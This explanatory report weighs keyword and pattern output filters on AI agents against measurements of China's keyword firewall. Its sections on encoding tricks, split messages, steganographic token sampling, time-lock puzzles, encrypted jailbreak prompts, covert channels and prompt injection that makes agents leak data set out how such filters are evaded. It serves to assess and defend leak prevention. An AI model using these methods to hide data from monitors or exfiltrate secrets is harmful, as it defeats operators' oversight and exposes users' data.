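# Keyword and Pattern Filters on AI Agent Outputs: The Evidence from Internet Censorship

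## What output filters on AI agents match and what they guard

An output filter on an AI agent is a program that checks what the agent sends out and blocks, masks or flags any text that matches a forbidden word, a pattern or a known secret. Companies install these filters to keep passwords, customer records and internal documents from leaking through an agent's messages and actions. Internet censors, above all in China, have used the same technique for more than twenty years, matching posts and web traffic against lists of forbidden words. Researchers have measured what those lists miss, how much harmless text they block and how writers get around them. Filters on agents have a shorter record, so the research on censorship can help in judging how much protection they give.

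### Agents and their output channels

Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text to a person, an AI agent also takes actions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the American standards agency, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. The model is usually a language model, which produces only text. The scaffolding runs some of that text as commands, such as searching the web, querying a database, sending an e-mail or writing a file. It then returns the result to the model as more text, and the loop continues until the task ends.

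Any of these steps can carry data out, and each route out is an output channel. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in systems of cooperating agents, lists seven: the final reply, messages between agents, the arguments passed to a tool, the data a tool returns, shared memory, logs, and stored files or records. Among the tool arguments, web addresses are easy to overlook. Even fetching a page sends its address to the server that hosts it, and that address can contain data.

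In the benchmark's runs with several agents, El Yagoubi and colleagues found private data that the task did not require in 27.2% of final replies and 68.8% of inter-agent exchanges. A filter that checks only final replies cannot catch the leaks between agents. Part of the gap comes from a strict definition, which counts an unneeded field passed from one agent to another as a leak even if it never leaves the company's systems. The five models tested also all date from 2024, so the shares may differ for newer ones.

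Products differ in which channels they check. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four places where a check can run: the user's input, a tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are still in preview, and an operator has to configure them. The filter on AWS's Bedrock service does not evaluate the arguments that a model writes into a tool call, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII stands for personally identifiable information). A customer's e-mail address therefore goes unmasked to a tool that writes a file. Yet AWS's advice to agent builders, *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, lists filtering only user-facing replies as a mistake and recommends one filter across every output path. A builder who follows that advice has to send tool arguments through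 the filter in a separate step. AWS's *Create your guardrail* also warns that blocked content appears as plain text in the service's invocation logs if the operator has turned those on.

An operator can install a filter for personal information and still have nothing that stops an outgoing leak. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware*, a component for a popular agent-building library, checks user input by default but leaves its checks on model output and tool results switched off. OpenAI's *Contains PII*, a check in the company's guardrails library, masks by default, but masking does not work at the output stage, so the operator has to choose blocking there. MuleSoft's *LLM PII Detection* inspects responses and reports what it finds, but never blocks them.

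A filter can also sit at the edge of the machine or the network, where it covers any program that tries to send data. The August 2026 version of grith's *DLP gate* (DLP is data loss prevention, the industry term for this kind of scanning) checks web requests, network connections, shell commands and newly started processes. Encryption makes this scanning harder. The firm Permit offers a proxy that relays agents' traffic to outside services, and its *Security* page describes a default mode that forwards encrypted connections unread. The operator has to switch on interception before the proxy can inspect a request's contents.

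### The matchers, from exact strings to normalised text

The simplest matcher looks for one fixed sequence of characters. Bedrock's word filters, for example, look for the exact word or phrase that the operator enters.

A word list contains many such entries and usually has a setting for whether capitalization must match. Typical entries in Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* block "CONFIDENTIAL" only in capitals, block "INTERNAL USE ONLY" regardless of case, and mask "api_key" regardless of case. Masking replaces only the matched text with asterisks, so the last entry hides the label "api_key" but leaves the key itself visible next to it.

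A regular expression describes the shape of a string instead of its exact characters. Cloudera's pattern for one kind of AWS credential requires the letters AKIA followed by sixteen capital letters or digits. The prefix makes accidental matches rare, since a random run of twenty capital letters and digits begins with AKIA only about once in 1.7 million cases. Patterns without a prefix are weaker. Cloudera's example for US social security numbers requires three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, so it misses a number typed with spaces and wrongly matches a part number in the same format. A list of such strings or patterns is a lexical denylist.

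Some identifiers contain a check digit, and a filter can use it to throw out false matches. Payment cards use the Luhn test:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Where doubling gives a number above nine, subtract nine.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled. The number is valid if the total divides by ten.

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which payment firms use for testing, passes the Luhn check because doubling every other digit, starting with the 4, brings the sum to 30, which is divisible by ten. For any set of preceding digits, only one last digit passes, so a random number has a one in ten chance of passing. The check therefore removes about nine in ten of the order numbers and tracking codes that a broad pattern for long digit strings would match, and leaves the rest as false alarms. Help Net Security's *Pipelock*, a report on an open-source firewall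 for agents, lists four such validators, for cards, international bank accounts, US bank routing numbers and cryptocurrency keys, alongside 48 credential patterns.

When the operator already holds the secret, the filter can compare outgoing text with the stored value instead of looking for text shaped like a secret. GitHub masks secrets in its build logs this way. Permit's proxy filters what the agent receives. It keeps the credential, adds it to requests on the agent's behalf, and scrubs it from the responses, so that the agent never has the secret to leak. The proxy searches for the raw value, two variants of Base64 (a common way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols), lowercase hexadecimal, and in some cases the percent-coding of web addresses. It misses a secret that a service echoes in different letter case or with its characters escaped in another notation. An exact-value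 filter almost never matches a long random secret by accident, but it has to store the secret, and Permit's proxy doesn't encrypt that store unless the operator turns encryption on.

The last step up is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before matching starts. It covers small disguises, such as full-width letters or invisible spaces between characters, and encodings, which are reversible rewritings by a public rule such as Base64. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* states that the service does not decode Base64, hexadecimal or URL encoding. OpenAI's check standardises Unicode characters. It can also look for personal data inside all three encodings, but that option is off by default and the documentation gives no number of layers. The May 2026 version of grith's *DLP gate* decodes one layer of Base64 or hexadecimal; the August version describes eleven credential patterns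 and does not mention decoding. On the documented figures, data encoded twice gets past these filters, and decoding more layers would not solve the problem because text can be rewritten in unlimited ways.

All these matchers also check one piece of text at a time. Google's service checks each response without considering the earlier conversation. According to grith's May documentation, when data is sent in several parts, the tool scans each part separately. If an agent sends a secret in two halves, the filter may miss both.

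### Four kinds of sensitive data

How well a matcher can do depends first on what it has to find.

| Kind of data | Example | Matcher that can address it | What gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format credentials | An API key with a known prefix | Regular expression, with a checksum where one exists | Keys in a format nobody has listed; encodings the filter does not undo |
| Known exact values | A database password in the operator's vault | Exact-value match, ideally after normalisation | Secrets nobody registered; unforeseen encodings |
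| Personal data with loose formats | Names, street addresses, phone numbers | Regular expressions for the regular part; a trained model for the rest | Unusual spellings and layouts; cases that turn on context |
| Facts that can be restated | A diagnosis, a planned merger | A word list, for particular names only | Any wording that avoids the listed words |

An API key is a long random string that identifies a program to an online service, and often anyone who holds it can use the service as its owner. Card numbers are personal data, but their fixed length and check digit let a filter match them much as it matches credentials. Names and addresses have no such regular format. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), an account of the gateway through which a payments company sends prompts to outside models, notes that a date or a number may be innocuous in one context and confidential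 in another. The company therefore combines pattern rules with a detection model trained to use the surrounding text, and it claims that this reduces exposure but does not guarantee protection. AWS likewise describes its personal-data filter as a probabilistic model that depends on context. Much of what vendors sell as a filter therefore combines string matching for regular formats with machine learning for the rest.

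The recall of such a detector is the share of real leaks it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it wrongly stops. Because leaks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If an agent sends 10,000 messages and ten of them contain a leak, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches nine leaks and stops about a hundred harmless messages. Operators can usually raise recall by accepting more false alarms. Google lets them choose the sensitivity of its content and injection filters, and warns that the most sensitive level can block a high volume of legitimate traffic, which censorship researchers call overblocking.

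El Yagoubi and colleagues tested ways of detecting disclosures on 1,000 segments of agent traffic. Their scenarios contained planted markers, made-up identifiers in valid formats, and facts in ordinary language. Searching for the markers alone caught 8% of disclosures and flagged no harmless segments. Adding patterns for structured data, such as social security and card numbers, caught 18% and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless segments. A language model that judged whether a segment disclosed a protected item caught 93% and wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless segments.

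The 18% figure applies to agents that handle case files and discuss them in their own words, and shouldn't be read as the recall of pattern matching in general. The scenarios came from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and 82% of the detected leaks were reworded, so only the judge could find them. The same technique should do far better on a stream of API keys.

### Accidental and directed leaks

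An accidental leak is sensitive data sent out by mistake and undisguised. For example, an agent might paste a whole customer record into an e-mail because the record was in its context and seemed helpful. In a directed leak, an attacker, a user or malicious code deliberately extracts the data and may also disguise it. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in agents, cites an attack in which a person with only ordinary access to an agent crafts prompts that make the agent reveal items from its memory.

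In prompt injection, an attacker who never talks to the agent can hide instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or an incoming e-mail, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the problem to the underlying technology, which does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with legitimate authority that an outsider can trick into using that authority for the outsider's benefit. The attacker can therefore influence the route of the output a filter is meant to check, as well as its wording. AWS's guidance for builders notes that attempts to extract data do not always target the user-facing reply.

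An invented record shows how much the same filter's performance can vary. Mara Lindqvist owns a bakery in Leeds. A software supplier's file on her contains her e-mail address, the test card number above, an API key with "sk-" followed by 32 letters and digits, and a note that she has fallen two payments behind since her divorce. The supplier's filter uses regular expressions to find e-mail addresses, card numbers and keys of that form. It also checks card numbers with the Luhn test and decodes one layer of encoding. It has no model for recognizing names or interpreting meaning.

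Suppose an agent copies the record verbatim into a message to an outside contractor. The key and the e-mail address each match a pattern, and the sixteen digits match the card pattern and pass the Luhn test. If the operator has set the filter to block, it stops the whole message, including the note about the divorce, which matched no pattern. If the operator has set it to mask, the contractor receives the message with three blanks and can still read Lindqvist's name, her arrears and the note about the divorce. AWS recommends masking for most sensitive data and blocking for credentials and private keys, so the presence of a key can cause the filter to withhold personal facts that no pattern matches.

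If the agent instead summarises the record, saying that the owner of a Leeds bakery has missed two payments since her divorce and pays with a card ending in 1111, no pattern in the supplier's filter matches. AWS's model-based filter might detect the card, since AWS lists bare last-four digits among the things it recognises. The summary reveals the private facts in full but doesn't leak the key, because there is no reason to include it and describing a key doesn't give anyone access. To use the key, a recipient needs every character, or some form from which every character can be recovered.

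That last possibility matters when someone is trying to get the key. If a prompt injection makes the agent encode the record once and send it out, this filter decodes it, finds the key and stops the message, but it misses the key if the record is encoded twice. The data and the filter are the same as in the accidental case, but here someone has chosen how the data is encoded.

### Censor, speaker and reader

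In internet censorship, a government, or a company answerable to one, keeps a list of forbidden expressions. A filter compares each message a person writes with the list, and other people read whatever gets through. With an output filter on an AI agent, the agent takes the writer's place and the operator takes the censor's. The operator writes the denylist, decides whether to block, mask or flag a match, and bears the consequences when harmless messages are lost. The reader is whoever or whatever receives the output, such as a customer, a contractor, another agent or an outside service. In a directed leak, someone wants the forbidden content to arrive, as a censored writer usually does, while in an accidental leak no one does.

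A person whose post disappears may guess the reason, try another spelling and tell friends what worked. An AI agent's output, however, comes from a language model, which constantly rewords text in its ordinary work, as in the summary of Lindqvist's file, without trying to evade a filter. Whether the model also adapts to a block depends on its instructions and on what the scaffolding reports back to it.

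An AI agent's output may go to an attacker's server. Chinese internet users often replace a forbidden word with one that sounds the same, which works only if human readers can still recognise the meaning. An attacker's server can decode the output by any method the attacker has prepared, so the output can take forms that no person could read.

An output filter may guard random strings, such as API keys. An API key has no synonyms and almost never appears by chance, so a rule that matches it exactly blocks almost no harmless output. Censors usually want to suppress a topic, which people can also refer to through synonyms, nicknames and allusions, many of them made of words that have innocent uses. A diagnosis or a planned merger is much closer to such a topic than an API key is.

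## What string matching can guarantee in principle

An API key has no synonyms, but a sender can still write it in other ways. Suppose the sender and receiver share a reversible rule that turns any text into different text. Moving each letter three places along the alphabet, for example, turns "bakery" into "ednhub", which a denylist entry for "bakery" will not match. If the sender applies such a rule to the key, the filter finds no match and lets the message pass, and the receiver reverses the rule to recover the key exactly. A string filter can guarantee that a particular string does not leave, but whether the information in the string stays inside depends on which rules the two sides share and which of those the filter undoes.

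A filter can catch an encoded message if it reverses the encoding before searching. If it shifts every outgoing text back by each of the 25 possible amounts, no alphabet shift will get "bakery" past it. It can handle Base64, or any other fixed set of encodings, in the same way, but the guarantee covers only the encodings it reverses. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a theoretical paper on proving that a model does not leak, builds this limit into its definitions. In its main example, an output counts as a leak if one fixed decoder turns it into protected content in a practical amount of time. The definitions exclude leaks that no efficient decoder recognises, so a proof of safety would not cover them.

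### Listing encoded forms or decoding first

Suppose an operator worries about ten known encodings, and a sender may apply up to three of them in a row. One layer gives 10 forms of a secret, two layers give 100 and three give 1,000, so each secret has up to 1,110 encoded forms. The operator could add them all to the denylist, which for 500 secrets would mean up to 555,000 extra entries. A fourth layer would raise the maximum for each secret to 11,110.

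Even these figures are too low, because some encodings allow many spellings of the same text. Percent-coding replaces a character with a percent sign and two digits, but the replacement is optional for ordinary letters and digits. A 40-character key therefore has 2<sup>40</sup> percent-coded spellings, about 1.1 trillion. Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so the encoded form of a key also depends on its position in the message and the characters next to it.

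Decoding before matching scales better than listing encoded forms, because a single percent-decoder turns all of those trillion spellings back into the same key. The filter keeps one entry per secret, tries each decoder on the message, and then tries each again on the results, down to the chosen depth. In the worst case that also means 1,110 decodings, but the number does not grow with the number of secrets, and many attempts fail immediately (text with a "z" in it is not hexadecimal). Decoding also works with regular expressions, which helps an operator who knows only that a credential starts with AKIA and so has no exact value to encode.

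Neither method helps against an encoding rule that the operator has not thought of, and some leaks involve no encoding. *TRAP* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that extract private data from language models, lists encoded leaks, paraphrases, secrets split over several turns, and implicit leaks, which give the attacker enough to infer the private fact. For example, an age and a birth month help to reconstruct a date of birth. A filter that stored earlier messages might rejoin some fragments, but no decoder can turn a paraphrase back into the sentence on the denylist.

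### The theorem on censoring meaning

Two groups have turned the reversible-rewriting argument into formal theorems. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) separates rules about strings (syntactic) from rules about meaning (semantic). A lexical denylist is syntactic, and checking a message against it is easy. "Do not reveal a customer's diagnosis" is semantic, and so is the operator's real aim of keeping outsiders from recovering an API key.

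Their theorem concerns semantic rules and rests on three assumptions. First, the model can apply any reversible rewriting that a user describes. Second, the user may know how to reverse a rewriting that is unknown to the filter's operator. Third, a rewritten text is as impermissible as the original if the recipient can reverse the rewriting. Together, these assumptions imply that a filter that judges only outputs must permit every output or none.

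The proof pairs each permitted output with a forbidden one. Suppose the filter permits "Good morning" and forbids a sentence containing the key. Some reversible rule swaps the two. The model could have produced "Good morning" by applying that rule to the forbidden sentence, and the recipient might know the rule. In that case "Good morning" reveals the key, so the filter ought to forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted output.

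Applied to a real agent, the argument is weakest at the step from "the recipient might know the rule" to "the filter ought to forbid it". That step makes sense only if the operator demands certainty against every conceivable recipient. An attacker who does not yet have the key cannot arrange in advance for "Good morning" to stand for it. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker needs a rule that works for any key.

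Encryption is such a rule, and their appendix describes the extreme case, the one-time pad. Sender and receiver share a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit where the pad has a 1. Every pad is equally likely, so every output is equally likely whatever the message. Even a filter with unlimited computing power could not tell an encrypted secret from an encrypted greeting. The two sides must share the pad, or a shorter key that serves a similar purpose. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant one in the model's training data, or that the user and model could agree on a key by publicly exchanging numbers from which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute it.

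The first assumption may not hold for a weaker sender. The 2023 version of the paper noted that language models often made arithmetic mistakes, and a single mistake spoils an encoded key. A model that gets each character right 99% of the time would encode a 40-character key without error only about two times in three. But an agent that can run code can use it to do the encoding. The revised version, *Position* (2024), also gives an example in which GPT-4-turbo returned unsafe answers in encrypted form and other models did not recognise them as harmful.

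The third assumption does not apply if the receiver is too weak to undo the disguise, because the disguised key is then useless to them. In an accidental leak, nobody has agreed on a rule for disguising the key, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a filter will miss it.

The theorem also assumes that the filter checks only outputs. An attacker who sends the rewriting rule to the model as an instruction has to get it past any input filter, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not cover a filter that examines inputs and outputs together. Such a filter has a different limit when the instruction is a program. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can determine for every program whether running it would print a key. Real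 computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers may not reliably find the undecidable cases. An operator can also block any program that the filter cannot analyse, though this would block some useful programs too.

### Hiding a message in ordinary prose

The output of a one-time pad looks random, so an operator could block anything that looks random, though this would also block some harmless file hashes and compressed attachments. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction that evades this filter too, because its output has the same statistics as ordinary text.

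A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software uses random bits to draw one. The construction replaces those bits with an encrypted message, which looks just as random, so the resulting text is as natural as any other text from the model. A receiver who has the model can recompute the probabilities and work back from the chosen words to the bits. If two words each had a probability of one half, the choice between them reveals one bit. A word with a probability of three quarters corresponds to three of the four possible pairs of bits, so the receiver can't tell from that word alone which pair the sender used. The scheme carries the remaining uncertainty into the next draws until later words resolve it.

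The whole proof depends on this step, which works only if the model has many plausible outputs. The formal theorem requires the output to have high entropy, meaning it is unpredictable enough to hold the hidden message. An agent that can answer only "approved" or "declined" can hide at most one bit in its answer.

No efficient filter can detect hidden text of this kind when the sender and receiver share a secret key. Ball and colleagues remove the need for a shared key by using a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that its maker can finish quickly but that takes anyone else a set amount of time. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats this *t* times, where *n* is the product of two primes. Starting from 2 with *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The maker can take a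 shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. Dividing 2<sup>10</sup> by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2<sup>4</sup> is 16. The proof assumes that for a large enough *n*, nobody without the two primes can skip steps, even with many processors working at once.

The puzzle's solution is the encryption key, and the model hides both the puzzle and the encrypted message in its choice of words. A receiver extracts them, solves the puzzle by repeated squaring and decrypts the message. A filter that must decide before it could solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the text from harmless output. By the theorem, for every model there is another model, about as fast, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's harmless outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model does.

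The paper also has a theorem on filtering prompts, which needs a different condition from the result on outputs. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), the prompt theorem requires the filter to use substantially less computation than the model it guards. The output result instead compares the filter with the receiver. The 2026 conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, concludes that output filters cannot prevent harm if they have less computing power than the end user. An attacker's server can work on one message for a day, while a filter that holds up every reply may have only a second. The result no longer applies if the receiver has no secret key and no more computing power than the filter. The filter could then do any decoding that the receiver can, provided the filter's operator knows the method.

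The theorem assumes that someone has built the sending model for this purpose. The paper acknowledges that the model's behaviour may seem contrived, but argues that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works on every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a fair argument about guarantees, but it gives little indication of how likely an ordinary agent is to leak this way. A prompt injection can change what a model writes, but it does not normally give the model control over the random draws, which the provider's software makes. A hijacked agent would need to run a separate program to compose the cover text.

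The 2026 version adds experiments with much simpler disguises. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety rules, through two small filter models. Llama Guard let through 34% of the plain prompts and 88% once they were encrypted by shifting letters. For Shield Gemma the figures were 79% and 92%. These filters were screening inputs for harmful requests, so the percentages do not carry over to leaked credentials. The results show that a small filter can miss a disguise far easier to undo than a time-lock puzzle. A filter that tried all 25 shifts would have recovered the original prompts, though it would still have let through those that passed in plain text.

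### Confinement and the capacity of a channel

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it passed none of the data to the program's owner. The program could save the data in a file for the owner to collect. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy. Or it could vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program running alongside it could read the data from changes in performance.

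Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For an AI agent, the text of an e-mail is a legitimate channel and the time of sending is a covert one, but a denylist inspects only the text. Lampson also pointed out that even a very faint covert channel can carry data reliably, if slowly, with a suitable code, as long as the program has some effect on the system.

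Lampson's rule for closing legitimate and covert channels is that the customer must determine everything the program puts into them. For instance, a customer can work out the bill from published prices, so the program cannot influence it. An operator who applied the rule strictly to an agent would have to fix the text, recipient and timing of every message, which would leave little for the agent to do. According to slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. With agents, the legitimate channel is also hard to close, because operators usually want free text from them.

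Lampson mentioned a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting how much information a channel can carry. The limit comes from counting the messages a sender can choose between. With 8 possible messages, each one carries at most 3 bits, because 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this kind of bound to cap how quickly an attacker could smuggle data out of an AI company's server inside ordinary-looking responses.

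Suppose an agent may send only one of 8 fixed replies, and an attacker wants a 160-bit key. Each reply carries at most 3 bits, so the attacker needs at least 54 replies. In free text, 27 Base64 characters could carry the whole key. If the agent sends one reply a day and the operator replaces the key every 30 days, the attacker learns at most 90 bits before the key expires. The other 70 bits leave more than 10<sup>21</sup> possibilities to try.

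This bound holds for every encoding, including those not yet invented, and a denylist can offer nothing similar. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a monitor built on the same idea. The monitor searches what an agent sends for sensitive values, and uses a ledger of channel capacity to limit leakage through encodings that the search does not recognise.

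The count has to include everything the attacker can observe. If the agent can also choose between four times of day, each message carries 2 more bits. A choice of 16 recipients adds another 4, if the attacker can tell which of them received the message. Each message then carries 9 bits in total, so 18 messages are enough for the key. The attacker can also observe silence, so an agent that may send one of the 8 replies or nothing has nine options in each period. This reduces the minimum from 54 periods to 51.

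Glukhov and colleagues also propose fixed replies, in the form of pre-approved templates. They argue that an encrypted secret is very unlikely to match a template by chance. Yet their worst-case attack needs only two permitted outputs. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for the secret one bit at a time in separate conversations. A list of approved replies therefore limits a leak only if the operator also limits how many replies the agent sends. The templates also contain blanks, such as a name or a subject line, and a blank that accepts free text restores most of the capacity that the template removed. Their follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), concludes that proper defences against such piecemeal extraction will always make the system somewhat less useful to honest users.

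A capacity limit protects long random keys far better than it protects small facts. Whether Mara Lindqvist, the bakery owner in the earlier example, is behind on her payments is a single bit, so one of the 8 replies could reveal it. The only complete protection for such facts is to keep them from the model. *TRAP* offers a proof that, under its assumptions, instructions and safety training can reduce the chance of leakage but cannot eliminate it, whereas withholding the private data from the model can. Information-flow controls, which restrict where data may go based on its source, are a less drastic option.

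### Questions for measurement

The theorems apply to a capable sender and a receiver who is ready to decode, and an accidental leak usually involves neither. How much a filter stops in practice depends on how often senders disguise what they send, which cannot be derived from any theorem.

Some unintended leaks contain no string for a filter to match. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports experiments that gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. In models with 12 billion parameters or more, the word still shaped the story enough to leak, while models with 3 and 8 billion showed no such effect. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes an attack based on a related effect. A secret in the model's context slightly shifts the probabilities of the words in an unrelated answer, and an attacker with a copy of the model can use those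 shifts to test candidate secrets. The attack requires a prepared attacker and a model with public weights, but the sender does not have to cooperate or encode anything.

Attackers may not use all the disguises available to them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that compared replies with known secret values let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The paper credits this partly to the filter having only a finite set of values to check. But each value can be encoded in unlimited ways, so the result depends on which attacks the researchers tried and which encodings the filter could undo. Tests are also needed to establish which encodings China's national firewall or any commercial product can undo. Only records of real incidents can show whether attackers use disguises such as a second layer of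 Base64.

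## Measurements of keyword filtering in China's national firewall

China's national firewall, often called the Great Firewall, is a system of devices that inspect internet traffic crossing the country's border. Among other methods, it scans unencrypted web requests for forbidden keywords and breaks the connection when it finds one. The person making the request sees the connection fail, so researchers can test the filter without help from its operators. Studies from 2007 and 2021 examined the keyword lists in detail. Newer work has mostly measured lists of forbidden websites, so the best figures for keywords are several years old.

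### How the firewall breaks a connection

To load an unencrypted page, a browser sends the web server a short text message called an HTTP request. Its first line includes the path, the part of the web address after the site's name, which often contains search terms. Headers come next, including the Host header, which names the site. A body may follow, such as the contents of a form. Every device that relays the request can read all of it.

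The firewall inspects a copy of the traffic. When a device finds a keyword, it sends forged "reset" packets to both computers, and each closes the connection because the packets appear to come from the other. For about 90 seconds afterwards, the firewall also disrupts new connections between the same two machines, even if they contain nothing forbidden. *ConceptDoppler* (Crandall, Zinn et al., 2007) measured this disruption. *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?* (Rambert, Weinberg et al., 2021) found it still in place, though by then only 50–75% of requests leaving China failed while it lasted.

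Since the device has only a copy, it cannot hold back the original request, and the server may answer before the resets arrive. Crandall and colleagues sometimes received a full page even though their request contained a forbidden word. A censor can tolerate a request getting out as long as the reader rarely sees the answer, but an agent's request may itself contain a secret, so an output filter has to hold each message until the check is finished.

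To test a word, a researcher sends a request containing it across the border and watches for a connection reset. Using existing websites can make the results hard to interpret. A search page usually repeats the search term in its reply, so either message could have triggered the reset, and the firewall may treat popular sites differently. Rambert and colleagues therefore ran their own servers inside and outside China. A client could request a forbidden term by its number, and the server would return a page containing the term, so that only the reply contained the keyword. They found no evidence that the firewall inspected replies, although in 2006 a Cambridge team had reported resets triggered by replies.

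### Finding a hidden list through related words

China does not publish its list of filtered keywords, so Crandall and colleagues had to guess what was on it. They took candidates from the links in Chinese Wikipedia, which contained 942,033 different terms. At five seconds per probe, testing every term once would have taken about 55 days, not counting a 100-second wait after each hit, and the list could have changed in the meantime. They instead tested the terms closest in meaning to topics they expected the censors to care about.

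They measured closeness with latent semantic analysis, which starts with a table that has a row for each term and a column for each of 94,863 articles. Each cell records how often the term appears in the article. A weighting step reduces the influence of terms that appear in almost every article. The method then compresses the 94,863 columns into 600 composite ones that preserve as much of the overall pattern as possible. After compression, two terms can have similar rows even if they never appear in the same article, provided they tend to appear alongside the same other terms.

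The similarity of two terms is the cosine of the angle between their rows. Suppose there were only two composite columns, roughly "politics" and "sport". A term with scores (3, 1) and another with (6, 2) point in the same direction, so their similarity is 1, although the second has higher scores. A term with scores (0, 2) has a similarity of about 0.32 to either.

Crandall and colleagues started from 12 seed concepts. Some were plainly sensitive, such as *Epoch Times*, a newspaper associated with the banned religious movement Falun Gong, while others, such as "tsunami" and "Germany", were speculative. They probed the 2,500 terms closest to each seed and found 122 blocked keywords. A control list of 2,500 random terms contained four blocked keywords. Probing the terms for each seed took an average of 3.5 hours.

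The guidance helped far more with some seeds than with others. The *Epoch Times* list contained 37 blocked terms, 16 of them among the first 500, where random selection would have found about one. But the twelve lists averaged only about 13 blocked terms each, and the list for Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, contained none. A searcher therefore needs several seeds, because even an obviously sensitive one can fail.

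Each blocked word found can also seed a new search. In a public FAQ, the ConceptDoppler team invited readers to send in blocked words so that the system could search for others related to each one. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar crawl through topics that a language model refuses to discuss, in which each term tends to lead to related ones. Those refusals come from the model rather than a separate filter, but both methods use the system's responses to find out what it blocks or refuses.

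An organisation that puts confidential topics on an agent's denylist runs the same risk. If the list includes the name of a company the organisation plans to buy, an employee who suspects a deal could ask the agent for a sentence about each plausible target and see which one is blocked. The search works only if the person can influence the text and observe the result, and the operator can slow it down by limiting attempts. Random credentials are much safer from this kind of search if the filter reacts only to the whole key, because a nearly correct guess then gets the same response as a completely wrong one.

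The probes also revealed terms that the censors probably never meant to block. Chinese speakers write foreign names with characters chosen for their sound, and the last two characters of "Westphalia", pronounced roughly "falen", alone triggered a reset. Crandall and colleagues suspected that the censors added this entry to catch alternative spellings of "Falun". A short entry catches more variants than a long one but also blocks more unrelated text, in this case the names of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the city of Münster.

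### Missing filters and busy hours in 2007

A word on the list did not always trigger a reset, because filtering depended on the route a request took. Crandall and colleagues sent requests containing "FALUN" to 296 web servers in China, and the routes to 84 of them (28.3%) had no filtering. On the other routes, less than a third of the filtering took place at the first router inside the country, and in one case the filtering device was 13 routers in.

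Some requests also got through on a route that did have a filter. For 72 hours in February 2007, the team alternated "FALUN" with a harmless word in requests to one Chinese site. The share of "FALUN" requests that got through followed a daily pattern and at times exceeded a quarter. The team suggested that the filter became less effective when the network was busy.

They argued that the system could still work like a panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching at any moment. On this view, the firewall only has to catch people often enough to make them censor themselves. That argument is of little use to an agent's operator, because an agent that leaks a customer record by accident did not weigh the risk of being caught, and an attacker who wants an API key needs it to get through only once.

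### The 2021 study and the word "search"

Rambert and colleagues drew their test words from three sources:

- 669 keywords from a list that the researcher Xia Chu had published in 2014, after probing 50 million Wikipedia addresses.
- About 220 terms that they picked, with help from native Chinese speakers, from the titles of the most viewed Wikipedia articles of March 2020.
- 16,475 terms that they selected in the same way from lists recovered from Chinese chat apps, which have keyword filters of their own.

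A single response is weak evidence of whether a word is filtered, because the firewall misses some forbidden requests and its 90-second penalty can break harmless ones. The test program therefore repeated each request every quarter of a second for up to five minutes, and accepted a result only after ten identical responses in a row. It then sent harmless requests until ten had succeeded, so that the penalty from one word did not affect the test of the next.

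On average, only 75% of requests with a forbidden keyword in a monitored position led to a reset. Requests that should have been harmless triggered the firewall 1–3% of the time. The 75% figure covers only words already known to be on the list, in parts of the request that the firewall inspected. It is therefore not the filter's recall for forbidden topics, which would also have to count keywords in uninspected parts of the request and writers who used different words.

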